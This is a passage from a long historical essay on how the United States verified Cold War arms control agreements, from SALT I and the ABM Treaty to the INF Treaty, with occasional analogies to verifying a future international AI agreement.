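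Still, monitoring turned out to need no extra launches. In 1969 the NRO had planned on four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year. It estimated that monitoring an agreement might in the worst case require six of each, at an extra cost of $144 million, partly because it might have to search built-up areas for mobile ABM launchers twice every six months. It actually launched three HEXAGONs in 1972 and three in 1973, then two a year. The Space Review attributes the decline to better satellites and to a treaty that was not very demanding to monitor.

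Much of this equipment would have existed without any treaty. An NRO officer wrote in October 1972 that collection would focus on threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not". But the talks helped save HEXAGON, which the Nixon administration had cancelled in 1969 to cut spending. The CIA replied that the American SALT proposals assumed pictures from HEXAGON, and Nixon reversed the cancellation.

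### Limits that fitted the tools

The Interim Agreement limited launchers because American satellites could find them. A silo doesn't move and takes a long time to dig. Missiles are much easier to hide, since a spare one can sit in any large enough warehouse, and the agreement did not limit how many a country made or stored, nor did it limit warheads. The assumption was that a missile without a launcher is of limited use in a war, so the number of launchers gives a rough idea of how much a country could fire.

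Several rules kept the launcher count meaningful. A country could modernise its missiles, but it could not turn launchers for light or old ICBMs into launchers for modern heavy ones. It also could not "significantly" enlarge a silo, which the negotiators agreed meant increasing its present dimensions by more than 10–15%. The percentage gave photo analysts something to measure, but the limit was still loose, because a silo 15% wider and 15% deeper has about 52% more volume (1.15³ ≈ 1.52).

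The two sides couldn't agree on what a heavy missile was, so the Americans stated their own definition. James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, admitted to a senator that he was not sure how binding such a unilateral statement was.

The Americans wanted to ban land-based mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. The Soviets refused, arguing that a freeze should not apply to weapons neither side had yet. So the agreement covers only fixed launchers, and the Americans settled for another unilateral statement, that deploying mobile ones would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

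A complete ban would have been easier to check than a numerical limit. A photograph of a mobile missile is evidence of a violation if the treaty bans them all, but not if it allows 100, because the missile may be one of the 100. Perry judged in 1977 that NTM might credibly verify a total ban on mobile ICBMs but were unlikely to confirm a limit on their number.

The ABM Treaty used bans in this way. It prohibited ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Apart from 15 launchers that each side could have at test ranges, it confined permitted systems to small areas, so an ABM site anywhere else was a violation. It also banned launchers that could reload rapidly, because 100 of these could have done the work of many more. A country could build new early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outwards. This made them less useful for guiding interceptors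 over the interior, and satellites could see where a large radar stood and which way it faced.

The rule on anti-aircraft missiles was the hardest to make verifiable with the available tools. Some American defence technologists feared that the Soviets would upgrade theirs, especially the SA-5, to shoot down ballistic missiles. The CIA thought this far-fetched, and in 1970 a Soviet official told the Americans that it would require replacing nearly every component of the SA-5. The treaty forbids giving weapons other than ABM systems the ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, but satellite photographs cannot show whether a weapon has that ability. So the treaty also forbids testing such weapons "in an ABM mode", and the Americans listed events that they would count as such a test. These included firing an interceptor at a target that flew like a strategic missile and testing an interceptor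 at an altitude too high for shooting down aircraft.

Major General Lew Allen, who ran the NRO's West Coast office, wrote in August 1972 that the list in effect obliged the United States to collect the intelligence needed to detect such tests. He expected this to be difficult because anti-aircraft missiles often flew without telemetry, so the Soviets could withhold it without giving the Americans grounds to protest.

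The SALT precedent only partly supports premise 3, that large violations leave signs outsiders can see. The negotiators mostly chose limits whose violation would be visible, and left out or postponed much of the rest. SALT therefore shows that two rivals could find something important to limit that both could see, but not that whatever matters most in an arms race will be visible. An AI deal would also need to limit something both important and visible, as missile silos were.

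### A private place to raise doubts

The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint American and Soviet body that also served the Interim Agreement. Either government could bring it questions about compliance or about situations that "may be considered ambiguous", such as a hole in the ground whose purpose was unclear from a photograph. The Commission also dealt with unintended interference with NTM, worked out procedures for dismantling old weapons, and considered amendments.

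The Standing Consultative Commission had no inspectors and no power to rule that anyone had cheated. Governments gave it information "on a voluntary basis". A government dissatisfied with the answers could protest publicly, respond with weapons of its own, or withdraw from either agreement on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

The Commission met in private, as the SALT delegations had. The two governments had made the talks private to encourage frank exchanges, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *SALT 1*. When compliance questions arose, privacy also let a government explain an odd-looking building, or stop work on it, without public humiliation.

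According to the US government's history of the treaty, reproduced by the Danish site Fredsakademiet, in every case the Americans raised in the Commission, either the Soviets stopped the activity or additional information allayed American concern. At a review in 1977, the two sides agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment. This assessment comes from a party to the treaty and covers its early years. Soviet compliance later became much more contentious.

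Even private complaints could help the Soviets hide things better, because each one revealed something about what American intelligence could detect. On one occasion a Soviet ABM radar near Moscow illuminated an American satellite, which might have counted as interference. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO objected because a protest would reveal that the satellite had collected data from the radar. One little-considered problem of verification, according to Perry, was that the United States might have to disclose that it knew about a violation in order to stop it.

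### Secret satellites, public treaties

Both governments relied on satellites that neither officially discussed. In 1972 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, called the photographic satellite "the primary means of verification for SALT", but he was speaking at the opening of a classified museum display. The public phrase was "national technical means". The NRO was anxious to avoid what it called a "fact of" statement, an official admission that the United States operated intelligence satellites.

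One motive was to keep the satellites' abilities secret. Officials also feared that open talk of spying from space would provoke an international confrontation. Euphemism let each side accept the other's satellites without saying so.

Secrecy made the agreements harder to defend at home, since Congress and the public needed to know that the United States was watching the Soviets. In May 1969, the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite system built only to verify arms agreements. The United States could have used these satellites to back up a complaint while keeping its other satellites secret, but the government rejected the proposal.

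President Carter officially acknowledged American photographic satellites only in 1978, but Scientific American's *Reconnaissance and Arms Control* had already described satellites in February 1973 as the chief means both countries used to verify SALT I.

### What stayed unlimited

The Interim Agreement's greatest omission was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to different targets. Under the agreement, a country could use MIRVs to multiply its warheads without building new silos. In June 1972 a White House official put the American total at about 5,900 warheads on 1,710 missiles, against 3,700 for the Soviets, according to Stephan Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). The Soviets began deploying their own MIRVs in 1974 and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM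 force.

Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, predicted this in 1969, when he told Nixon's National Security Council that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". An AI deal that capped only the number of chips could similarly push developers towards more efficient training methods.

SALT I did not limit multiple warheads partly because such a limit would have been hard to verify. Time's *A Season for Reason* explained in 1969 that a spy satellite cannot show whether a missile in its silo has one warhead or several. In 1977, Perry still called the ability of national technical means (NTM) to make this distinction "nonexistent".

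Flight tests were easier to watch, so a ban on testing MIRVs looked more promising than a ban on owning them. But the NRO struggled to define such a ban. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, as American spy satellites did when they dropped their film. CORONA and GAMBIT each carried two capsules, and HEXAGON carried four. Film capsules usually slow down high in the atmosphere, while warheads keep most of their speed. But Allen, then a colonel, warned in October 1969 that a country could test a warhead with almost any weight and drag. He concluded that none of the features visible from outside would support a precise, verifiable definition.

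Other experts disagreed. According to Kieninger, the State Department, the arms control agency, an outside advisory committee and Henry Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could safely monitor a ban on MIRVs and ABM systems without inspectors. In 1969, Smith had proposed going further, with a general stop to new missile launchers, MIRVs and ABM systems. Kieninger considers this easier to verify than a partial limit, but Nixon did not let Smith present it to the Soviets.

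The offers the two sides did make, in April 1970, had little chance. The Americans proposed to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and demanded on-site inspection. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, and refused inspection. Each offer suited the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished their tests and could have stockpiled MIRVs legally, while the Soviets had not started testing and needed to catch up. A member of the American delegation later told the broadcaster WGBH that a test ban was "the real handle" for verification, and that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted one. Washington refused the delegation's request to add a production ban to the American offer.

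Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep MIRVs and demanded inspectors to make sure the Soviets would reject a ban. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger gave three reasons for keeping MIRVs, none of which was verification: they were the only funded programme for countering the Soviet build-up, he and his colleagues doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and the Soviets had ignored hints about a ban. Satellites couldn't count warheads, but that alone probably isn't why the agreement left MIRVs out.

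In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford provisionally agreed that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 launchers, a limit that satellites could not check on their own. American press reports from 1975, which Perry cites secondhand, describe a partial solution for one type of large Soviet missile. The Soviets would leave special MIRV-handling equipment in the open beside the silos that held MIRVs, so that American satellites could photograph it.

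## What Cold War monitoring caught and what it missed

Within about a year of the signing in Moscow, American intelligence was finding Soviet activity that might violate the 1972 agreements. The findings and their timing are a good test of premises 3 and 4, that large violations leave signs outsiders can see and that the other side detects them early enough to respond. Soviet conduct under a separate 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a much harder test.

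### Silos, covers and a larger missile

Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission until 1976, told senators at a secret hearing in 1979 that the United States had raised eight questions at the commission about Soviet compliance. The declassified transcript is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The table gives five of these questions, using an official report printed with the transcript.

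| What the Americans noticed | When | Soviet explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra silos of a new design | 1973 | They were for launch control | The Americans accepted this in early 1977 |
| An SA-5 anti-aircraft radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles | 1973–74 | The treaty allowed radars for range safety and measurement | The tracking stopped soon after the Americans complained |
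| A new missile, the SS-19, much larger than the one it replaced | First test April 1973 | The Soviets had never accepted the American size limit | SALT II defined the limit |
| A new ABM radar in Kamchatka | October 1975 | The site was already a test range | Both sides agreed to treat it as one |
| A large net over a test silo | Early 1977 | The agreement did not cover this | The Soviets removed the net |

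The extra silos looked the most alarming, because the Interim Agreement banned new ICBM launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) estimated that there were about 150 and noted that they had the same cylindrical shape, blow-away doors and suspension equipment as missile silos. But even this critical study called it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles, since they knew the Americans would notice. American intelligence found the silos quickly, but the government took about four years to become confident of their purpose.

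Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that analysts could not work out the SS-19's volume with any precision until some time after its first test. The Heritage Foundation study puts it at about 100 cubic metres, against 69 for the SS-11, the missile it replaced. Yet intelligence had not detected any silo growing by more than the permitted 10–15%. (Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the agreement, thought this allowance applied to a silo's depth or its width but not to both.) Graybeal said the silo rule was meant to keep a much bigger missile, the SS-9, out of SS-11 silos, and that nobody should have expected it to stop the SS-19. The Americans cared about the size of the missile but had managed to limit only the size of the silo, so the Soviets had broken a unilateral American statement but not the agreement.

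A satellite photograph of a covered missile silo could not show whether the cover was keeping out snow or hiding a new missile. The Americans had long put small shelters over their Minuteman silos to keep out the weather during construction work. In 1973 they switched to prefabricated ones of about 250 square metres, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier type. Between four and twelve silos were covered at any time, for up to four weeks each. The Soviets complained that this was deliberate concealment, which Graybeal considered their only legitimate complaint. The Americans insisted that the shelters were innocent, but cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

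American intelligence counted Soviet submarine launchers well but not perfectly. The Soviets could exceed 740 only if they scrapped older launchers to compensate. Before one session of the Commission, American analysts expected the Soviets to report being six over, though they knew that one more submarine might have put to sea. The Soviets reported being 23 over, and the analysts then confirmed the higher figure. This was not a violation, because the Soviets had already started dismantling 34 old launchers. They later missed a deadline for dismantling 41 others, and admitted it before the Americans could raise it. This was the only clear violation Graybeal knew of.

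Monitoring also produced false alarms. In 1975 officials investigated whether the Soviets were blinding American satellites, perhaps with lasers. Analysts concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

### Coded test signals

The Americans could use Soviet missile telemetry only if they could read it. By the mid-1970s the Soviets were encrypting some of it, reportedly including data from tests of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. According to the Heritage Foundation study, analysts later decoded SS-20 signals and concluded that the missile had carried about 900 kilograms of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached the United States.

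Encryption is easy to notice because the listener still receives a signal but can't read it. The Americans lost the information in the signal, such as data on a missile's size and accuracy. The official report of July 1979 nevertheless concluded that encryption had not violated the Interim Agreement, because it had not impeded verification of the agreement's terms. This is reasonable if the terms mainly concern launchers, which analysts could count from photographs.

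SALT II was going to limit the missiles themselves more closely, so the signals from missile tests mattered more. In December 1978, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was negotiating the treaty, the Soviets encrypted data from a test of their heaviest missile, the SS-18. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, a press report from the period, this was the second time the United States had raised serious questions about the practice. The same report places the issue in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the official list of questions raised there omits it. The Americans then warned Moscow that the new treaty would forbid such tests, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had agreed to a provision allowing each side to encode only data that the other did not need for verification.

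The warning did not work for long. By early 1980 the Soviets had encoded key data from a test of a new submarine missile, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Secret test irks America*. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* says the Soviets later encrypted more than 90% of the test data from another missile, the SS-X-25.

The Soviets could exploit this rule, because the Americans could show that a coded signal impeded verification only by explaining which measurements they needed, which would reveal how they monitored the tests. Graybeal had warned the senators about this "slippery slope". When the Americans later complained about the SS-25, a Soviet commissioner denied the charge and asked them to specify the parameters.

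### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The United States took a long time to spot a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, even though it had two buildings ten storeys high. An American satellite photographed the unfinished station in July 1983, on a routine sweep according to the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983). The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* says that the Soviets had been building it for several years and must have planned it at least five years earlier. Dewey complained that a forbidden radar, presumably this one, went unnoticed for about 18 months, which is less than the newspaper's account implies.

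The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Siberian radar was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia. It pointed away from that border, north-east towards one almost 4,800 kilometres away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. In January 1984 the White House included the radar in a study of Soviet violations, and *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* (Kaplan, 1985) called it the most critical of them. Over the next year, officials went from calling it "almost certainly" a violation to calling it a definite one, as *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* reported.

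By 1987, people without access to secret satellites could check part of this. A Swedish company, Space Media Network, released a commercial satellite picture that appeared to support the American claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

The Soviets replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. But in an internal note of December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet arms control official, wrote that the radar did contradict the treaty, because its antenna faced inland to cover missiles approaching from the north-east. The Soviets stopped building it in October 1987. The following year they offered to dismantle it if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament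 that the station was "an open violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

The Krasnoyarsk radar is the best evidence in the record for premises 3 and 4. The violation was important and the radar was enormous, and a satellite found it about four years before the Americans expected it to start working. Even a working radar could not shoot down missiles by itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* pointed out that a missile defence would also need interceptors and smaller radars, which the Soviets could add later. When the two governments discussed dismantling the station, an American memo in the State Department's published records said that the Soviets had to remove its early-warning capability and that the time they would need to build another such radar had to return to what it had been. The second condition was meant to preserve the warning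 time on which premise 4 depends.

Analysts could never tell from the photographs what the radar was for. American officials feared that it would direct a nationwide missile defence, while Katayev's note suggests that the Soviets wanted to fill a gap in their early warning. The rule concerned where a radar stood and which way it faced, both of which the photographs could show. But the exemption for tracking objects in space did depend on the radar's purpose, and the Soviets used it as their excuse.

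### The biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about six weeks before the SALT agreements were signed. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors and does not mention NTM. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

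The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded the programme it had promised to give up. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories disguised as a civilian producer of vaccines and other medical goods. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

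The Americans did have suspicions. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Some months later, reports from Soviet émigrés reached the West, and analysts rechecked their satellite pictures of the area and found signs of an accident. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this credible for years. The US government publicly accused the Soviets of breaking the convention. *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, an American paper from October 1985, shows that officials were still deciding whether to raise the subject at the next meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission.

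But they did not learn how big the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. The main expansion had gone on for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected, while American satellites passed overhead.

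This is a serious problem for premise 3. The programme was large in both senses the argument needs, in its people, money and buildings and in its military importance. Satellites photographed many of the buildings but could not show what the people inside were growing, because much of the equipment for making a vaccine can also make a weapon. A large violation is therefore visible only if it also looks different from legal activity.

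The SALT clauses forbade new measures to hide work from satellites, but laboratory work is done indoors anyway. The Soviets could have complied fully with those clauses and still kept the programme secret.

### Verification is not the same as warning

In 1977 two RAND analysts wrote secret studies of these limits for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The government released both in 2025. Neither had gone through RAND's usual review, and one is marked as a preliminary draft, but the analysts had access to details about American satellites that public commentators lacked.

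*Breakout*, a draft by William Harris, distinguishes verifying a treaty's terms from warning, which means identifying dangers to the strategic balance, including those that grow while both sides comply fully. Breakout warning is the part of warning that deals with massive violations and with what happens if a treaty lapses.

A government can be good at verification but bad at warning. Harris thought this was increasingly likely, because negotiators were tempted to limit whatever they could check, even if other things mattered more. The items that SALT protected from concealment made up "a declining share" of those that affected strategic stability. SALT left out warhead accuracy, the ability to hunt submarines, breakthroughs in missile defence and the range of weapons outside the agreed ceilings. The Soviets were free to hide almost all of this, since the treaties banned only concealment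 that impeded checks on their own terms. Harris even thought one could read the wording as approval for hiding everything else.

In the other study, *Breakout Warning* (1977), Robert Perry says American policy was based on the assumptions that satellites could provide conclusive evidence about compliance and that the Soviets could not hide a serious threat for long enough to matter. If the Soviets believed both, they would not try to cheat. Perry doubted that the assumptions would stay true.

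One reason was that sharper pictures did not necessarily help analysts identify what was in them. The early CORONA satellites could distinguish objects about eight metres across. By 1977, Perry wrote, satellite pictures were not quite sharp enough to read a car's number plate but could show whether it had one. Yet analysts had become less sure what some objects were. They could recognise an intercontinental missile but could not always tell it from a similar one that lacked a booster stage.

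Perry also thought satellites would miss much of the preparation for a breakout, and that early signs of development, production or crew training would probably come only from communications intercepts, defectors or spies. Testing was harder to hide, but the evidence would still be ambiguous. Perry's view was much more pessimistic than Milburn and Watman's testimony two years later, which put the chance of a secret programme getting through four stages undetected at about 6%. If the Americans could detect only testing and deployment, with an even chance of noticing each, the figure would be 25% (0.5 × 0.5).

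Warning time was also short. A new ICBM took four to eight years to develop and deploy, but cruise missiles and mobile missiles would probably be quicker. Perry considered any weapon a candidate for breakout if the Soviets could prepare it secretly and then deploy it within nine months. A failure of American satellites could give them the opportunity, and the United States had few spares. He accepted that a breakout might seem unlikely, but he judged the means of detecting one "less than adequate" and thought the United States might have to ask for on-site inspection again.

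The Soviets never attempted the sudden missile breakout feared in the two studies, but the studies identified the right weakness. In the episodes above, the Americans generally found large fixed structures but had trouble determining what a structure was for, how well a weapon worked and what people did indoors.

### Did partial verification work?

Officials who ran the process thought so. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor on the Commission, said that every American question had been resolved and that none of the practices had affected the strategic balance. McCrory had no evidence that the Soviets had ever exceeded their limit on working ICBM launchers. This view explains why the Soviets took the net off the silo, stopped tracking missiles with the SA-5 radar, and reported more submarine launchers than the Americans expected. It explains less well why encryption increased after the Americans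 complained, and why building at Krasnoyarsk went on for four years after the discovery.

Critics such as Dewey concluded that the United States had tolerated cheating. That fits the encryption and the radar better. But the agreements allowed some of their examples, including the SS-19, and a government that thought it could cheat freely probably wouldn't have scrapped old launchers or admitted a delay before the Americans raised it. The United States also couldn't have tolerated most of the biological programme, because it didn't know about it. The Americans were slow to respond to the radar after finding it, but they failed to detect the violation at Biopreparat.

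Soviet compliance is also weak evidence that monitoring worked, because the Soviets may not have wanted to exceed the limits. Graybeal himself doubted that they would sign an agreement they would have to break to reach their military goals. The Americans could also judge their monitoring only by what they had found. Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist at the arms control agency, said, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden" (quoted by Everard in *Arms Control Discourse*).

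The end of the Cold War partly answered Katz. Former insiders revealed a huge biological programme whose scale satellites had missed, but there has been no comparable revelation of a hidden force of ICBM silos.

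## Senate fights over whether verification was adequate

Analysts could report what they had seen of Soviet forces, but it was largely up to the US Senate to decide whether that was enough for an arms treaty. The Senate argued over verification in six disputes between 1972 and 2010.

Under the Constitution, a president may ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty* (Ericson, 1988) explains that senators can also attach conditions by a simple majority. Some conditions bind only the president, but others change what the two countries have promised, so the other country must accept them. A senator who wants to stop a treaty without voting against it can therefore propose a condition that the other country is sure to refuse.

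A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by joint resolution. This takes a simple majority in each house, although ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes. In 1972 Nixon submitted the ABM Treaty as a treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement for approval by joint resolution. The State Department (1972) explained that the Interim Agreement was limited in scope and duration and would only fill the gap until a fuller treaty was reached. A 1961 law barred the president from limiting American arms without either a treaty or an act of Congress.

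For some other subjects, a president can make an executive agreement alone, with no vote at all.

### The ABM Treaty and SALT I, 1972

Verification was a minor issue in 1972. According to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011), Nixon told members of Congress he was not asking them to take his decision "on blind faith" and invited them to question Kissinger. A CIA (1972) memo shows officials preparing the agency's director, Richard Helms, to testify on 20 June. They expected verification to come up and discussed giving him a short statement, agreed between agencies, on how far the United States could safely rely on national technical means.

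Few senators challenged that reliance. The Foreign Relations Committee approved both agreements unanimously in July, and on 3 August the full Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. Ericson later complained that the Senate had rushed its hearings and paid little attention to whether the treaty would allow a future missile defence based on new technology. That omission caused a bitter argument in the 1980s over what the treaty meant, which had little to do with monitoring.

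The main fight in 1972 was over numbers. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, objected that the Interim Agreement let the Soviets have more missile launchers. The administration replied that the United States led in warheads, bombers and technology. Jackson answered that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). He proposed an amendment asking that any future treaty give the United States equal levels of strategic forces. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35, according to the roll-call database Voteview, and then passed the resolution approving the agreement 88 to 2. The House had already passed its version 330 to 7, and accepted the Senate's change 308 to 4.

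Some supporters had the opposite complaint. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the Pentagon had designed weapons such as MIRVs to get through a large Soviet missile defence. The ABM Treaty had removed much of the reason for them, but the programmes were continuing.

### SALT II and the listening posts in Iran, 1979

American satellites were better in 1979 than in 1972, but the dispute over verification was much fiercer, partly because SALT II limited more things. It capped each side at 2,400 long-range bombers and missile launchers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower caps within that total for missiles with several warheads.

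Satellites could not count warheads, so the negotiators agreed on a counting rule. The Federation of American Scientists explains that once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The Americans then needed to watch the tests, but did not need to know what was in each silo.

They also needed to measure the missiles. The treaty allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, and a modified missile counted as new if it differed from the old one by more than 5% in certain respects. Two American listening posts in northern Iran had been especially useful for this because they were close enough to the Soviet test site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, to pick up a missile's signals early in its flight. The United States lost both posts during the Iranian revolution, a few months before Carter signed the treaty.

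The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (Barlow, 1979) quotes both sides. Carter said that the United States would discover, in time to respond fully, any violation that might affect the strategic balance. Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, replied that American intelligence could still count large, fixed objects such as uncamouflaged silos, but that everything else was uncertain. Luttwak said CIA director Stansfield Turner had told Congress that it would take five years to acquire the means to verify the treaty reliably.

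Harold Brown, the defence secretary, put the delay at about a year. The two estimates are compatible if Turner meant replacing everything that the Iranian posts had collected and Brown meant collecting enough to check the treaty. Milburn and Watman made this distinction in their Mershon Center testimony. Military planners want to know as much as possible about a Soviet missile, they argued, but a treaty requires evidence only about the features it limits. The United States still had other ways to watch the tests. (It later replaced some of the lost coverage with listening posts in western China, which it ran jointly with the Chinese.)

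Even these supporters of the treaty conceded gaps in verification. They estimated that the Soviets might secretly deploy 100 ICBMs of an existing type. They also said nobody could verify a cruise missile's range, because armed forces can rely on one without testing it near its full range.

A hundred missiles would be less than 5% of the 2,250 allowed. Barlow's list of each side's assumptions helps explain why people disagreed about whether that mattered. The administration thought the two forces were roughly equal and that small differences were unimportant. Opponents thought the United States was already falling behind, so even small Soviet gains would make things worse.

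Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, had more practical doubts. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979), he testified that he had withheld his support because of the loss of the Iranian posts. He changed his mind after intelligence officials briefed him in Washington, and he told the senators that no militarily significant violation could escape detection. Because the briefing was secret, it could reassure an ambassador or a senator but not the public.

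Senator John Glenn, a Democrat and an author of the main American law against the spread of nuclear weapons, said he could not support SALT II until the United States had replaced the monitoring capabilities it lost in Iran. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee sent the treaty to the full Senate by 9 votes to 6, and Glenn voted against it. Because he was not an opponent of arms control, his vote is good evidence that some objections about verification were sincere.

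Most of the leading critics had much broader objections. According to the historian Matthew Oyos, they saw the treaty as part of a general decline in American power and wanted more military spending as well as better verification. Oyos writes that the outcome was too close to call when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. In January, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and it never voted on the treaty.

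Both governments then said they would observe the treaty anyway. The Los Angeles Times (1987) noted that President Reagan called it "fatally flawed" but abided by it until 1986. His administration considered the treaty's verification inadequate for a binding agreement, yet stayed within the limits for five years while it judged that this suited the United States.

### The Threshold Test Ban, 1974–1990

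The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate did not approve it for 16 years. The main complaint was that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough to tell a legal explosion from one somewhat over the limit.

Scientists estimated the size of a test from the seismic waves it produced, with a formula of the form

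*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the seismic magnitude, *Y* is the explosive power in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend on the test site. The Americans knew the values for their own site in Nevada. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbed less of the energy, so the same bomb gave a higher reading there.

A small mistake in this correction has a large effect on the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.8 and the Soviet site adds 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who ignored the difference would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like an illegal test of about 355 kilotons.

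David Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987. In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, he describes how six American agencies split evenly that year over whether the Soviets had probably broken the limit on nuclear tests. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Secretary of Defense's office thought they probably had. The CIA, the State Department and the Energy Department did not. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation.

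Hafemeister thinks that the correction in use was much too small and that officials wanted to use the accusation to resist Mikhail Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. He was on the losing side, so his account of their motives needs some caution, but later measurements supported his technical point. In 1988 the Soviets let American scientists measure a test at Semipalatinsk directly, by timing how quickly the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb. This gave a much better estimate of the explosion's size. President George H. W. Bush withdrew the accusation in 1990.

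The two governments also agreed that year on new verification terms that let each side take its own measurements at the other's larger tests. The Senate then approved the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions by 98 votes to 0.

Better verification helped here by removing a specific doubt. But Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification: Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons*, also found that the negotiations showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. The delay also created some of the uncertainty. Under the original treaty, the two sides would have exchanged geological data about their test sites after ratification. By holding out for better verification, the United States went without that data, which would have improved its estimates.

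### The INF Treaty, 1988

Unlike SALT, the INF Treaty let the United States send inspectors. They could visit declared missile sites at short notice and keep a permanent team outside the missile factory at Votkinsk. Critics such as Senator Jesse Helms still worried about missiles at undeclared sites. The SS-20 was mobile, American agencies disagreed about how many the Soviets had built, and some estimates were well above Moscow's figure.

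The administration answered that the inspections and satellites together would reveal any militarily significant cheating in time. The treaty also banned the missiles completely, which made compliance easier to check than it would have been under a numerical limit.

Disputes about inspection rights delayed the treaty by a matter of days. In May 1988 the Senate's leaders postponed the debate until American and Soviet negotiators had settled them. The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5.

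Senators spent much more effort on who had the right to interpret a treaty. Since 1985, the Reagan administration had claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed it to develop and test space-based missile defences, contrary to what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. *The Treaty Power*, by Biden and Ritch, describes how the Senate responded with a condition written by Joseph Biden, then a senator. It required presidents to interpret the INF Treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The condition also made officials' formal explanations to the Senate part of that understanding. Reassurances about verification would fall under this rule if they described what the treaty required.

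The Soviets later destroyed 1,846 missiles. Hafemeister, who had worked for the Senate committee, judged that none of the six violations the American government listed was militarily significant. In one, the Soviets refused for ten days in 1990 to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk.

In a more embarrassing discovery, the United States learned in early 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had 72 SS-23 missiles, a type the Soviets had promised to eliminate. It found out when East Germany announced that it was destroying its own. The Soviets said they had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect. Inspectors had not found them because they were outside Soviet territory and nobody had declared them.

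In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker gave the Senate a slightly stricter standard for the next big treaty, START I. He repeated Nitze's definition of effective verification and added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk.

### The Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999

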